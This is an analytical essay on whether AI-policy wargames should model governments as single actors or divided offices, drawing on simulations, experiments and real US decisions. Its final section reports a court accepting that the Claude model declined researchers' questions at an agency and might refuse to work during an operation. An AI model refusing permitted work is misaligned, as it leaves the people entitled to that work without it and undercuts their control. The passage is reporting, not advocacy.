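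More detailed briefs may make this worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied simulated wage disputes and found that strikes lasted longer when the two sides had more biased ideas of a fair outcome. Background information about the dispute increased the bias, so a designer who adds pages of history to make an office more realistic may also make its player more stubborn. The bias was weaker after the negotiations than before them. If AI exercises work the same way, a short session may show players at their most partisan, whereas officials who have negotiated with one another for years may have learned to see the other side's point.

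### Players who guess what the organisers want

Participants may also act as they think the organisers expect, which researchers call a demand effect. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced their experiment. Before listing the weaknesses in their case, the students read that disputants often fail to think about such weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. Some may have taken this as a hint to compromise.

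AI exercises give players plenty of hints about what the organisers expect. Someone whose name card reads "Secretary of Commerce" may assume that the organisers want them to argue for business, and do so even if they think a real secretary would say something else. At an event about AI risk, the person playing a chief executive may assume that the company is supposed to be reckless. Players also have little time to establish their roles, and exaggeration makes a role easy to recognise. A real commerce secretary may have strong views on China, a long friendship with the president and hopes of another job, and any of these could matter more than the department's usual position.

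Organisers could check for demand effects by asking players afterwards what they thought the session was meant to show. If the players who expected a lesson about reckless companies also played their companies most recklessly, the organisers should put less weight on that result.

The scenario can also create disputes. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants argued over who was behind the cyberattack because the organisers withheld the answer until the second turn. Smith and colleagues report making small changes to the scenario and the proposed courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are normal when developing an exercise, but they may have given later groups more to disagree about.

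### Offices shape real officials too

The role-play experiments also weaken the case that the friction is an artifact. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which self-serving judgments prevented agreement, then reports the same kind of bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 law students to represent one side in a simulated injury case, note that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness among lawyers as well as law students. Representing a client seems enough to produce the bias.

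An official who has spent 20 years in the Defense Department will probably read an intelligence report with some bias towards the department's interests. Allison made much the same claim, that the positions officials take depend on the posts they hold. A role brief may therefore reproduce a bias that exists in real governments.

For that to be useful, the brief has to give the office the right interests, and job titles are a poor guide to those interests, as the split among Kennedy's advisers over Cuba showed. The experiments suggest that people given opposing roles tend to disagree, but they don't help a designer find out which roles are opposed in a particular government, or by how much.

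### Why China looked united

The American teams in *Intelligence Rising* had to deal with elections, Congress and the courts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no comparable rules for a power struggle in Beijing, a province that ignores an order, or a ministry that protects a favoured company. A facilitator could improvise one of these events, but in most games the Chinese government would face domestic opposition only if the players created it.

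Missing rules can also influence players who never test them. If Tencent's players expect the Chinese government to succeed whenever it tries to take over a company, they have little to gain by resisting and may as well cooperate from the start. Alphabet's players know that a takeover might fail, so they can risk bargaining. The two companies would then behave differently even if both teams had the same attitude to their governments.

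The players' knowledge was uneven too. Avin and colleagues noticed in early games that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but knew less about the heads of technology companies and AI laboratories. Players in the later games were mostly Western and had particular trouble with Chinese roles. Someone who follows American politics can easily think of a filibuster, a lawsuit or a leak to the press, but may have no idea how a Chinese ministry would delay an instruction from the top, so in the game the ministry obeys. Exercises will therefore tend to show the most friction in the countries whose politics the players know best.

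In the online game described above, one person played the whole Chinese government and had no colleague to disagree with. This player had played before, contacted the Tencent player early on and found him willing to cooperate. Afterwards, the player thought their moves had been aimed too deliberately at gaining influence abroad, and guessed that real Chinese politicians worry more about keeping their positions at home. This is only one game, but it shows how a player can suspect that domestic politics matters in China and still leave it out of their play.

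The picture of a united China may still be accurate, even if players based it on little knowledge, and only evidence from real Chinese decisions can settle the matter. But 43 games are not 43 observations of China. If most of the players had absorbed the same picture from the same newspapers, more games with similar people would only repeat it.

### Friction that an exercise leaves out

Exercises can also hide friction, so a calm session is weak evidence of a united government. RAND's sessions last two hours and require no preparation. The person playing the treasury secretary has no budget to defend, no staff to feel betrayed by a concession, and no old grudge against the person playing the secretary of state. They can quickly concede points that a real department might contest for a year. Light role-play also leaves them free to abandon the department's view.

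The format removes other common causes of dispute. In government, departments compete over which options reach the president, and in 1962 the Air Force's plan for a massive attack kept a limited air strike off the list for several days. RAND's participants start with a ready-made set of options. The facilitator must also get through two turns, which leaves little time for officials to obstruct a decision by raising further objections.

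Delay has no consequences either. RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, so a group that could not agree on anything in the first turn gets the same second scenario as a group that agreed quickly. Disputes over implementation cannot appear, because nobody has to carry out the group's recommendations.

Using experienced officials reduces this problem only slightly. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups included current or former senior officials in roles they had direct experience with. Such people can describe how their departments would react, but a former deputy secretary no longer has to win the department's support, and even a serving official knows that nothing said in the session will affect next year's budget.

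*Intelligence Rising* leaves out disputes within the US government, which it represents as a single team. No security agency can refuse to admit inspectors, and no regulator can miss a deadline. The game may therefore exaggerate conflict between the government and companies while understating conflict inside the government. These errors would not cancel out, because wrongly showing a company breaking a treaty does not correct a forecast that assumes the government will carry out the treaty on time.

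### Behaviour with no rule behind it

The strongest evidence against a purely artificial explanation is that the Chinese government and company teams planned together without being told to. The rules gave them a reason to stay apart, since each could win without the other.

American companies deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies did, although both had the same number of actions, could win in the same ways and received the same private opportunities to defect. These shared rules cannot by themselves explain the difference. The takeover checks differed between the countries and might explain some of it, but they concern nationalisation and do not obviously explain why a company that had agreed to build autonomous weapons would then build them in secret.

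The two-action limit likewise explains why governments had few policies, but not why the policies they chose often had little to do with the main problem. A team with only four actions in a presidential term has good reason to choose them carefully, but some government teams used theirs on lesser problems. They may not have understood how close the companies were to transformative AI, or may have found the familiar problems easier to deal with, and real governments could make either mistake.

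Even if no rule caused a result, the result may not reflect the real world. The players may have acted out beliefs they already shared about the two countries, and the facilitators' expectations may have affected what they noticed. Weuve and colleagues warn that problems can arise when participants in a game have more than one role, as the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* did. Uninstructed behaviour is good evidence of how informed people think states work, but its value as evidence about states themselves depends on how well those people know them.

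### A test for any report

A reader can examine any reported result with one question: would it survive if the organisers removed the role, rule or brief closest to it? In practice, this means checking a few things:

- **Could the players have done otherwise?** If the president had only two actions, slow policy was partly a matter of arithmetic. If a check blocked a takeover, the players did not discover that takeovers are hard.
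- **Would they still have had a reason to do it?** Take away the company's separate path to victory and imagine that both teams win or lose together. If the secret research would probably stop, the victory conditions deserve much of the credit.
- **Would different players have done the same?** The Chinese teams' cooperation does not depend on an instruction, but it might disappear if people with experience of Chinese ministries played the roles.
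- **If the session was harmonious, could anyone have caused trouble?** RAND's participants could argue, but none of them could block a decision, leak it or fail to carry it out.

A result that fails the test may still be true. Avin and colleagues saw players become overwhelmed by the growing number of research options and choose at random or settle for something good enough. They concede that this is partly an artifact of how the game works, but suspect that it reflects a real difficulty, especially if AI speeds up its own development. The suspicion is reasonable, but it needs evidence from outside the game, such as a study of how real laboratories choose their projects. Similarly, anyone who cites the games as evidence that American elections disrupt AI policy needs a real example.

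## Does splitting a state change results? Evidence from comparisons

An experiment can show whether splitting a state changes what it does only if it varies the split and holds everything else fixed. Laboratory studies that compare individuals with small groups come closest to this. Crisis games with cabinet roles and newer games in which AI language models play the officials are more realistic, but they mostly vary something other than the split.

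### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found in three large experiments that groups showed biases that push people towards conflict about as strongly as individuals did. People tend to think less of a proposal because a rival made it, to assume that harm was deliberate, and to gamble more when trying to avoid a loss. The result was similar whether the group had a hierarchy or all its members had an equal say. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and only slightly more prone to dissent.

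This result favours the simpler model. If one American official would distrust an inspection proposal because it came from Beijing, a committee of such officials probably would too, so one biased player can stand in for all of them. But the experiments concern errors that people share, so they don't show what happens when a security agency and a regulator want different things.

In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) varied how a group reaches its decision. In their game, one country has threatened another. The threatened country is strong or weak with equal probability, and only it knows which. It can give in or escalate. If it escalates, the country that made the threat must fight or back down.

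In one of the four versions, a country that gives in or backs down loses 10 points. A weak country that escalates gains 10 if its opponent backs down and loses 15 if the opponent fights. On average, bluffing therefore scores better than giving in as long as the opponent fights less than 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran 19 sessions at two universities in California, most of them with 40 rounds. In eight sessions, one person played each country. In six, teams of five decided by majority vote. In the other five, a team fought or escalated unless all its members voted against doing so. Team members earned the same payoffs, voted without talking to one another, and got new teammates every round.

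The voting rule can greatly change how often a team fights, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose each of five members independently has a 10 per cent chance of voting to fight. The team will fight less than 1 per cent of the time if it decides by majority, but 41 per cent of the time if it needs unanimity to avoid fighting.

The players only partly adjusted to the rule. Members of weak teams voted to escalate less often under unanimity than under majority rule in all four versions of the game, and the teams escalated significantly less in two. Teams facing an escalation fought more often under unanimity in all four versions. Kim and colleagues explain that under unanimity a single vote was enough to commit the team. Members of a weak team were therefore careful about bluffing, while one member willing to call a bluff could commit the whole team to a fight.

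So the same rule made one side more cautious and the other more aggressive. A forecaster who knows only that five people share a decision can't tell which effect sharing it will have. The effect also depends on what happens if the five fail to agree, and in this experiment they fought by default. Kim and colleagues did not test the opposite rule, under which all five must vote for a fight, although that is closer to a government in which several offices must approve an attack.

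The standard theory for unitary players, in which each side bluffs or fights just often enough to keep the other guessing, predicted behaviour worse than a coin toss would have. This is limited evidence against the unitary actor, because the theory also did badly when individuals played. The comparison between the two voting rules is more convincing, since payoffs and team size stayed the same. The comparison between teams and individuals is less well controlled, because the first individual sessions took place online during the pandemic, while all but one of the team sessions were in person.

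An earlier study by Kim and Palfrey used games closer to the tables in the first section. According to Kim and colleagues, it compared individuals with five-person teams in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a trust problem like the game in *The Manhattan Trap*. In the stag hunt, teams coordinated more often than individuals, and when they coordinated, they were more likely to reach the better outcome. Teams also cooperated more in prisoner's dilemmas where the temptation to defect was fairly weak, although previous experiments had found teams less cooperative than individuals.

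Group decisions might therefore make mutual restraint in AI easier. But nobody on these teams could profit from the team's loss, whereas an AI company might well gain from a race that leaves its country worse off. The experiments test the effect of several people sharing a decision, which is only part of what a split-state exercise adds.

### Approval at home

Experiments on committees give some evidence about whether requiring more people's consent delays agreement. Kim and colleagues review several in which members bargain over how to divide a sum of money. Miller and Vanberg found that three-person committees took longer to agree under unanimity than under majority rule. In a later study, larger committees had more delays than smaller ones under majority rule, but size made no difference under unanimity. When Agranov and Tergiman let five-person committees communicate, unanimity led to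 fewer delays. An exercise that gives every office a veto may therefore exaggerate delay if it leaves the players no time to talk privately.

These committees have no foreign partner, so they represent only the domestic half of a two-level game. An experimenter would test Putnam's theory of ratification by having two leaders bargain and varying whether a third person at home can reject the deal. If leaders tend to split the difference, adding an American agency with a veto to the inspection talks described earlier should raise the average deal from 9 inspections to 12.

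The experimenter could then vary whether the Chinese player knows the agency's minimum. If hiding it causes more talks to fail, a single American player with a known minimum of 10 would be a poor substitute for the leader and the agency. If hiding it makes no difference, the simpler model would have passed a fairly demanding test.

### Cabinet roles in a nuclear crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest of the crisis games, in which 580 players were divided into 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and takes over the region. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers a nuclear strike.

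The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, some had a command system vulnerable to one, some had both the capability and the vulnerability, and some had neither. Nobody played the neighbour, and the second scenario did not depend on what a team had done in the first, so the researchers could compare the teams directly.

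No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of teams with only the cyberweapon used them, as did 11 per cent of teams with both the cyberweapon and the weakness. No team without the cyberweapon did. Many players on vulnerable teams said the weakness had made them more careful because they could not be sure their own weapons would work.

Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence of cause and effect than facilitators' recollections, but it measures the effect of cyber capabilities. Teams in all four conditions had the same cabinet roles, so the results cannot show whether a single head of state would have acted differently.

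The roles were also weak. The Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview*, a script for running the game, gives players five minutes to divide up posts such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. Players are told to use the roles to think of options but not to let the roles constrain them. Each player receives a report for their own post and copies of everyone else's. The cabinet then submits one plan, by majority vote if it can't reach a consensus. Because the players have the same information and no separate goals, they have little reason to disagree. The game is in effect a single-team exercise, which makes it a useful model for a control group.

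Some teams chose to divide control of the state. They gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or proposed automating the launch, to protect vulnerable nuclear forces. One cabinet ordered commanders to retaliate even if the enemy had attacked only the command system. Nobody played those commanders, and according to the script, subordinates will carry out the plan. The game therefore ended before anyone could find out whether a commander might mistake a technical fault for an attack.

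Organisers can run randomised games with experienced players too. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, ran crisis games as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the organisers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI and found no observable effect on strategy. They could have randomised the division of the government in the same way.

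### Language models as officials

Experiments with people are expensive, so some organisers have tried language models. In December 2023, George Mason University ran the same simulated crisis with two versions of the US National Security Council's Deputies Committee, which prepares recommendations for cabinet members and the president. Nine people made up one committee, while OpenAI's GPT-4 played all nine members of the other and produced its joint recommendation.

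*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American destroyer breaks down near Taiwan and Chinese vessels surround it. Staff members played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns. The human committee chose naval escorts, offensive cyber operations and heavy sanctions, while GPT-4 preferred diplomacy and defensive measures. China backed down against the humans. Against GPT-4, it invaded two Taiwanese islands and kept up its blockade.

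The two committees differed in much more than whether nine people or one model made the decisions, so their results don't isolate the effect of dividing a government. The human deputies brought their own knowledge and experience, while GPT-4 received only job titles. The comparison also rests on a single game, in which the people playing China were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the game had no robust control. Comparing GPT-4 as one president with nine separate copies of GPT-4 as deputies would have tested the effect of division more directly.

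The organisers tried to record disagreement by asking every deputy, human or simulated, to rank their goals and say whether the discussion had changed their views. GPT-4's answers were inconsistent and often incomplete, so they are a poor guide to whether its nine officials disagreed as people would. The organisers also assumed that the president accepted all the recommendations and that the departments carried them out faithfully, which left no room for resistance afterwards.

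A second George Mason exercise, in November 2025, used a language model as the adversary. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that "ChatGPT 4.0" played Russia after a Russian drilling platform appeared in Norwegian waters. The instructions gave each Russian institution a weight, with the highest for Vladimir Putin's regime. The model had to summarise each institution's view in one line, but end every turn with one national decision. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Such adjustments were too small to change the model's behaviour much.

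Wolfe describes the result as a "frictionless state apparatus". The model produced well-coordinated military, diplomatic and economic moves, while the experts who reviewed the game associated real Russian operations with supply problems, corruption and reports that become distorted as they move up the hierarchy. They also expected sudden, personal risk-taking from Putin, which they did not see in the game. The instructions left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which may have made the simulated state look even more orderly.

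The human side was much less united. Fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries had 30 minutes per turn to reach a majority consensus. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. After Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with a complaint to the United Nations and staged video footage. Some participants then wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint.

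As with the American and Chinese teams in *Intelligence Rising*, the organisers had built more division into one side than the other. The attachés represented countries with different interests, while the instructions required Russia to speak with one voice, so the exercise doesn't show that people argue and models do not. Wolfe does suggest that language models tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers because of their training text, which would be a problem when simulating bureaucratic disputes. But both George Mason exercises used models well behind the best ones by 2026, and newer models might play stubborn officials more convincingly.

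Other systems mix people and models. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes open-ended wargames in which people play alongside or against simulated characters. The CIA designed the games with In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies. The project's aim is to learn how people and AI can work together in intelligence, but researchers could use a similar set-up to keep a human president in every run and vary only whether the other officials are separate characters with their own goals.

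Language models also make simulations easier to repeat. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports 90 simulations, each with six countries and 14 turns. That is more than twice as many runs as the *Intelligence Rising* review covers. Each country is played by one agent, a copy of a language model with its own instructions, so the study does not test division within a state. The study avoids real country names to keep the models from acting on expectations about those countries. Researchers could also leave out names to investigate why China looks so united in exercises. If a divided state cooperates smoothly when it is called "China" but the same divided state does not when it is unnamed, the unity probably comes from the model's assumptions about China.

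*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that most research of this kind has evaluated models or built better agents rather than directly addressing the main theoretical questions of international relations. The study also analyses the agents' private reasoning. In a split-state simulation, such records might show that a regulator objected to a decision before accepting it, although the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

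Simulations are easy to repeat, but more runs of one model only show more precisely how that model behaves, not how governments do. Before relying on simulated officials, researchers would need to run the same scenario with people and check that both groups disagree among themselves over similar things, about as often, and change their minds for similar reasons.

### The missing test

A direct test would use one AI scenario and vary only how the American players relate to one another. Suppose four people represent the United States in the inspection talks and another four represent China. The organisers recruit everyone from the same pool and randomly assign each run to one of three versions:

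| Version | American players' titles | American players' goals |
|---|---|---|
| Single-team | None | One shared national goal |
| Labels only | President, security agency, regulator, company | The same shared national goal |
| Split-state | President, security agency, regulator, company | A separate goal for each office |

The Chinese side, the information, the time limit and the facilitator's instructions stay the same. The approval rule also stays the same, because Kim and colleagues found that the voting rule alone can change behaviour. For example, a deal might always need the signatures of all four American players. Ideally, neither the Chinese players nor the facilitator would know which version they were in.

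The labels-only version isolates the effect of job titles. If it produces fewer agreements than the single-team version, the players are probably acting out what they think a regulator or a security agency is like. If only the split-state version produces fewer, the conflicting goals are responsible, and the next step is to check whether real offices have those goals. If all three versions give similar results, a single team would be enough for that scenario.

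The organisers should decide before the first run how to measure three outcomes. The first is whether the United States and China reach an agreement by the deadline. The second is how long the American side takes to answer an offer. Delay should have consequences, so the Chinese AI programme might advance every ten minutes. The third is how often the American side withdraws a decision it has announced or fails to carry it out. A single team can also reverse decisions, so the difference between versions matters more than the total.

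The number of runs depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Let *p* and *q* be the agreement rates in two versions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between them, and a 5 per cent risk of reporting one that doesn't exist, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

runs. If splitting the state lowers the agreement rate from 60 to 40 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94.1, which rounds up to 95.

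| Change in agreement rate | Runs per version | Runs for all three versions | Players needed, at eight per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 40% | 95 | 285 | 2,280 |
| From 70% to 30% | 21 | 63 | 504 |

These figures count runs because the eight people in a run share one outcome. Adding players to each run would not reduce the number of runs needed. Comparing every version with every other also calls for a stricter threshold for each comparison, which raises the requirement to about 126 runs per version for the smaller effect and 28 for the larger.

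A test for the larger effect is feasible. It would need fewer people than Schneider and colleagues recruited, and 63 runs is not many more than the 52 that RAND held in a single year. Detecting the smaller effect would take a much bigger programme. Measuring time to decision can give useful results from fewer runs, because time varies by degree, whereas an agreement is either reached or not. About 16 runs per version would be enough to detect an average delay of one standard deviation, the usual variation between runs.

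With ten runs per version, the formula gives only about an even chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 70 to 30 per cent, so finding no significant difference would not support representing the state as a single player. Even 21 runs per version would often miss a drop from 60 to 40 per cent, and a drop of that size would matter a good deal to anyone planning a real negotiation.

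## How the United States government has made decisions on AI

Real decisions provide a check that exercises cannot, because the officials who made them were not following role briefs. If internal bargaining changes what a government does, officials' positions should roughly follow their offices, and the results should sometimes differ from what the president wanted. If one player is enough to represent a government, knowing the president's preferences should have been enough to forecast the results. If the friction in exercises comes from their design, real decisions should show less friction or a different kind.

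Four American decisions from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test. They concern chip sales to China, state AI laws, a dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic, and the response to the AI incidents of 2026. Five questions apply to each:

1. Could someone who knew only the officials' job titles have guessed their positions?
2. How many days passed between proposal and decision?
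3. Did the president make an agency do something it had opposed?
4. Did a company go around the agency in charge?
5. Did the government carry out the decision?

### Chip exports to China

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration introduced licensing for such chips in 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to stay within the limits. One think tank estimates that Nvidia's H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and the company's Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200.

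The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, agreed in July to allow them, and then asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia also wanted to sell China a slimmed-down Blackwell chip. Officials including Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, blocked the request before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, supported selling the H200 as a compromise. They thought it would let Nvidia compete with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei without putting China ahead in AI.

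Job titles would have helped a forecaster only a little here. Rubio's objection is what one might expect from a secretary of state, but the Commerce Department both promotes American business and controls exports, so its secretary could have argued either way. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) that the bureau's mission was to "safeguard the crown jewels of the American economy", yet he had defended the H200 sales in January. Krasner's point that presidents choose their officials explains that defence better than Kessler's office does. The best-known critic from the security side, Matt Pottinger, was a former deputy national security adviser who no longer served a president. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that he told a House committee the sales would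 "supercharge" China's military modernisation.

Trump discussed the H200 with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December 2025 and announced on 8 December that he would allow sales to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The government took another 38 days to publish the new rule, under which BIS would consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China of half the quantity sold to American customers.

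Getting chips to China took much longer. On 24 February, 78 days after the announcement, a senior BIS official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler testified on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far".

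Kessler's statement and the licensing figures are compatible, but the number of licences suggested that the American government was opening the Chinese market, while the number of shipments suggested that the market was almost closed. Sales picked up after the testimony. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the family that includes the H200. On 17 November, it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

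American procedure caused only part of the delay. Nvidia said licensing had taken more than half a year, but Beijing was also reluctant to let the chips in, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for its permission. A single player acting for the United States who had decided to sell would still have needed Beijing's permission.

Nvidia bypassed the agencies. Huang took his case for the H200 directly to the president, and the company lobbied Congress. In 2025, with White House support, it led a campaign to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

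Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case moved to the Justice Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises this account from the *New York Times* and notes that Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The order of events raises a question about Nvidia's influence but doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer.

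Megaspeed became much more important in November 2026, when Huang acknowledged an affair with one of its former executives. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, and Beijing denied spying on him. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to. Meanwhile, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. According to Eastland, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed Commerce to issue the rule, even though Commerce was the agency in charge. Four days after the date Lau and colleagues give for the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed.

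The rule also undid a consequence of the change of president. In May 2025, the Trump administration shelved a Biden-era export rule. This decision left Chinese companies free to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and these rentals supplied an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The administration took about 18 months to address the rentals. Some players in *Intelligence Rising* likewise dropped their predecessors' strategies after an election.

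Congress also changed course on chip exports. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to put three export measures into the next defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed gave it on 3 December, 139 days after that report, though the bill still had to pass. The Republican leaders who came to support limits had let the Gain AI Act disappear a year earlier, while holding the same offices. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* attributes the change to the scandal and to the Democrats' victory in the November elections, which gave Republicans a reason to set their own terms before losing control of Congress in January.

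A model with Trump as the only American player would have predicted fairly well which chips the United States would let China buy. He allowed the H200 and has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, though nobody can tell whether he would have kept that position if Rubio had not objected. The model would not have predicted how few chips China received by July, or that Congress would move to write limits into law.

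### Overriding state AI laws

Trump also wanted a single national standard for AI in place of separate state laws. Most of the technology industry supported this, but he still could not get a law through a Congress that his own party controlled.

The first attempt would have attached conditions to federal broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, Trump asked for a federal standard in the annual defence bill or a separate one, and warned that China would otherwise catch up. On 2 December, the Republican leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill was not the right place for it. Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had opposed the idea, according to Broadband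 Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December, 163 days after the Senate vote. A draft had circulated in November, at most 40 days before he signed. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with such laws could lose part of their broadband funding. The order also assigned tasks to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

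The Justice Department had its task force by January, but the other agencies were slower. Commerce's 90-day deadline passed on 11 March, and its review was still stalled in May, along with the work of both commissions, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July, 202 days after the order, the FTC voted only to request comments on a proposed policy statement. None of these agencies is known to have objected to the order. The delay alone does not show that anyone was resisting, because the agencies may have been short of staff or their lawyers may have doubted that the order would survive in court.

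States continued to pass AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over it but before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) does not show that the lawsuits caused the change. If they contributed to it, the administration got some of what it wanted from Colorado without winning a case.

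Officials' positions matched the offices they held more closely in this dispute than in the one over chips. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, both attacked the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed federal plans to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). People who run state governments had a shared reason to defend their powers. Party still mattered, since Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, while DeSantis argued that an executive order cannot block states.

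In March, the White House and its allies in Congress tried a third time to preempt state AI laws, through a package of bills on children's safety online, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Their narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum and letting states keep any law that protects people more.

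A model that treats the United States as a single player with the president's preferences therefore fails badly on this issue. It would have predicted a national standard in 2025, and by December 2026 there was none. It is less clear whether this failure matters for a model of competition with China. Trump said that state laws would let China catch up, but the long fight over who should write the rules is not evidence that any rule slowed a laboratory down. The failure would matter more in a model of negotiation. If the United States had promised China uniform rules for American AI developers, the president could not have delivered them, and the breach would have been involuntary in Putnam's sense.

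### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms of use restrict what customers may do with its AI models, called Claude. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way to the Defense Department because he was concerned that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the company of endangering national security. On 3 March, within 30 days of the dispute becoming public, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain.

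Hegseth used two laws at once, and the courts have treated them differently. One is a section of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. In August, Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, found that he had used it unlawfully. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

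The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law does not require a bad motive. It was enough that the department could reasonably fear Claude might refuse to work during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, requires a hostile motive.

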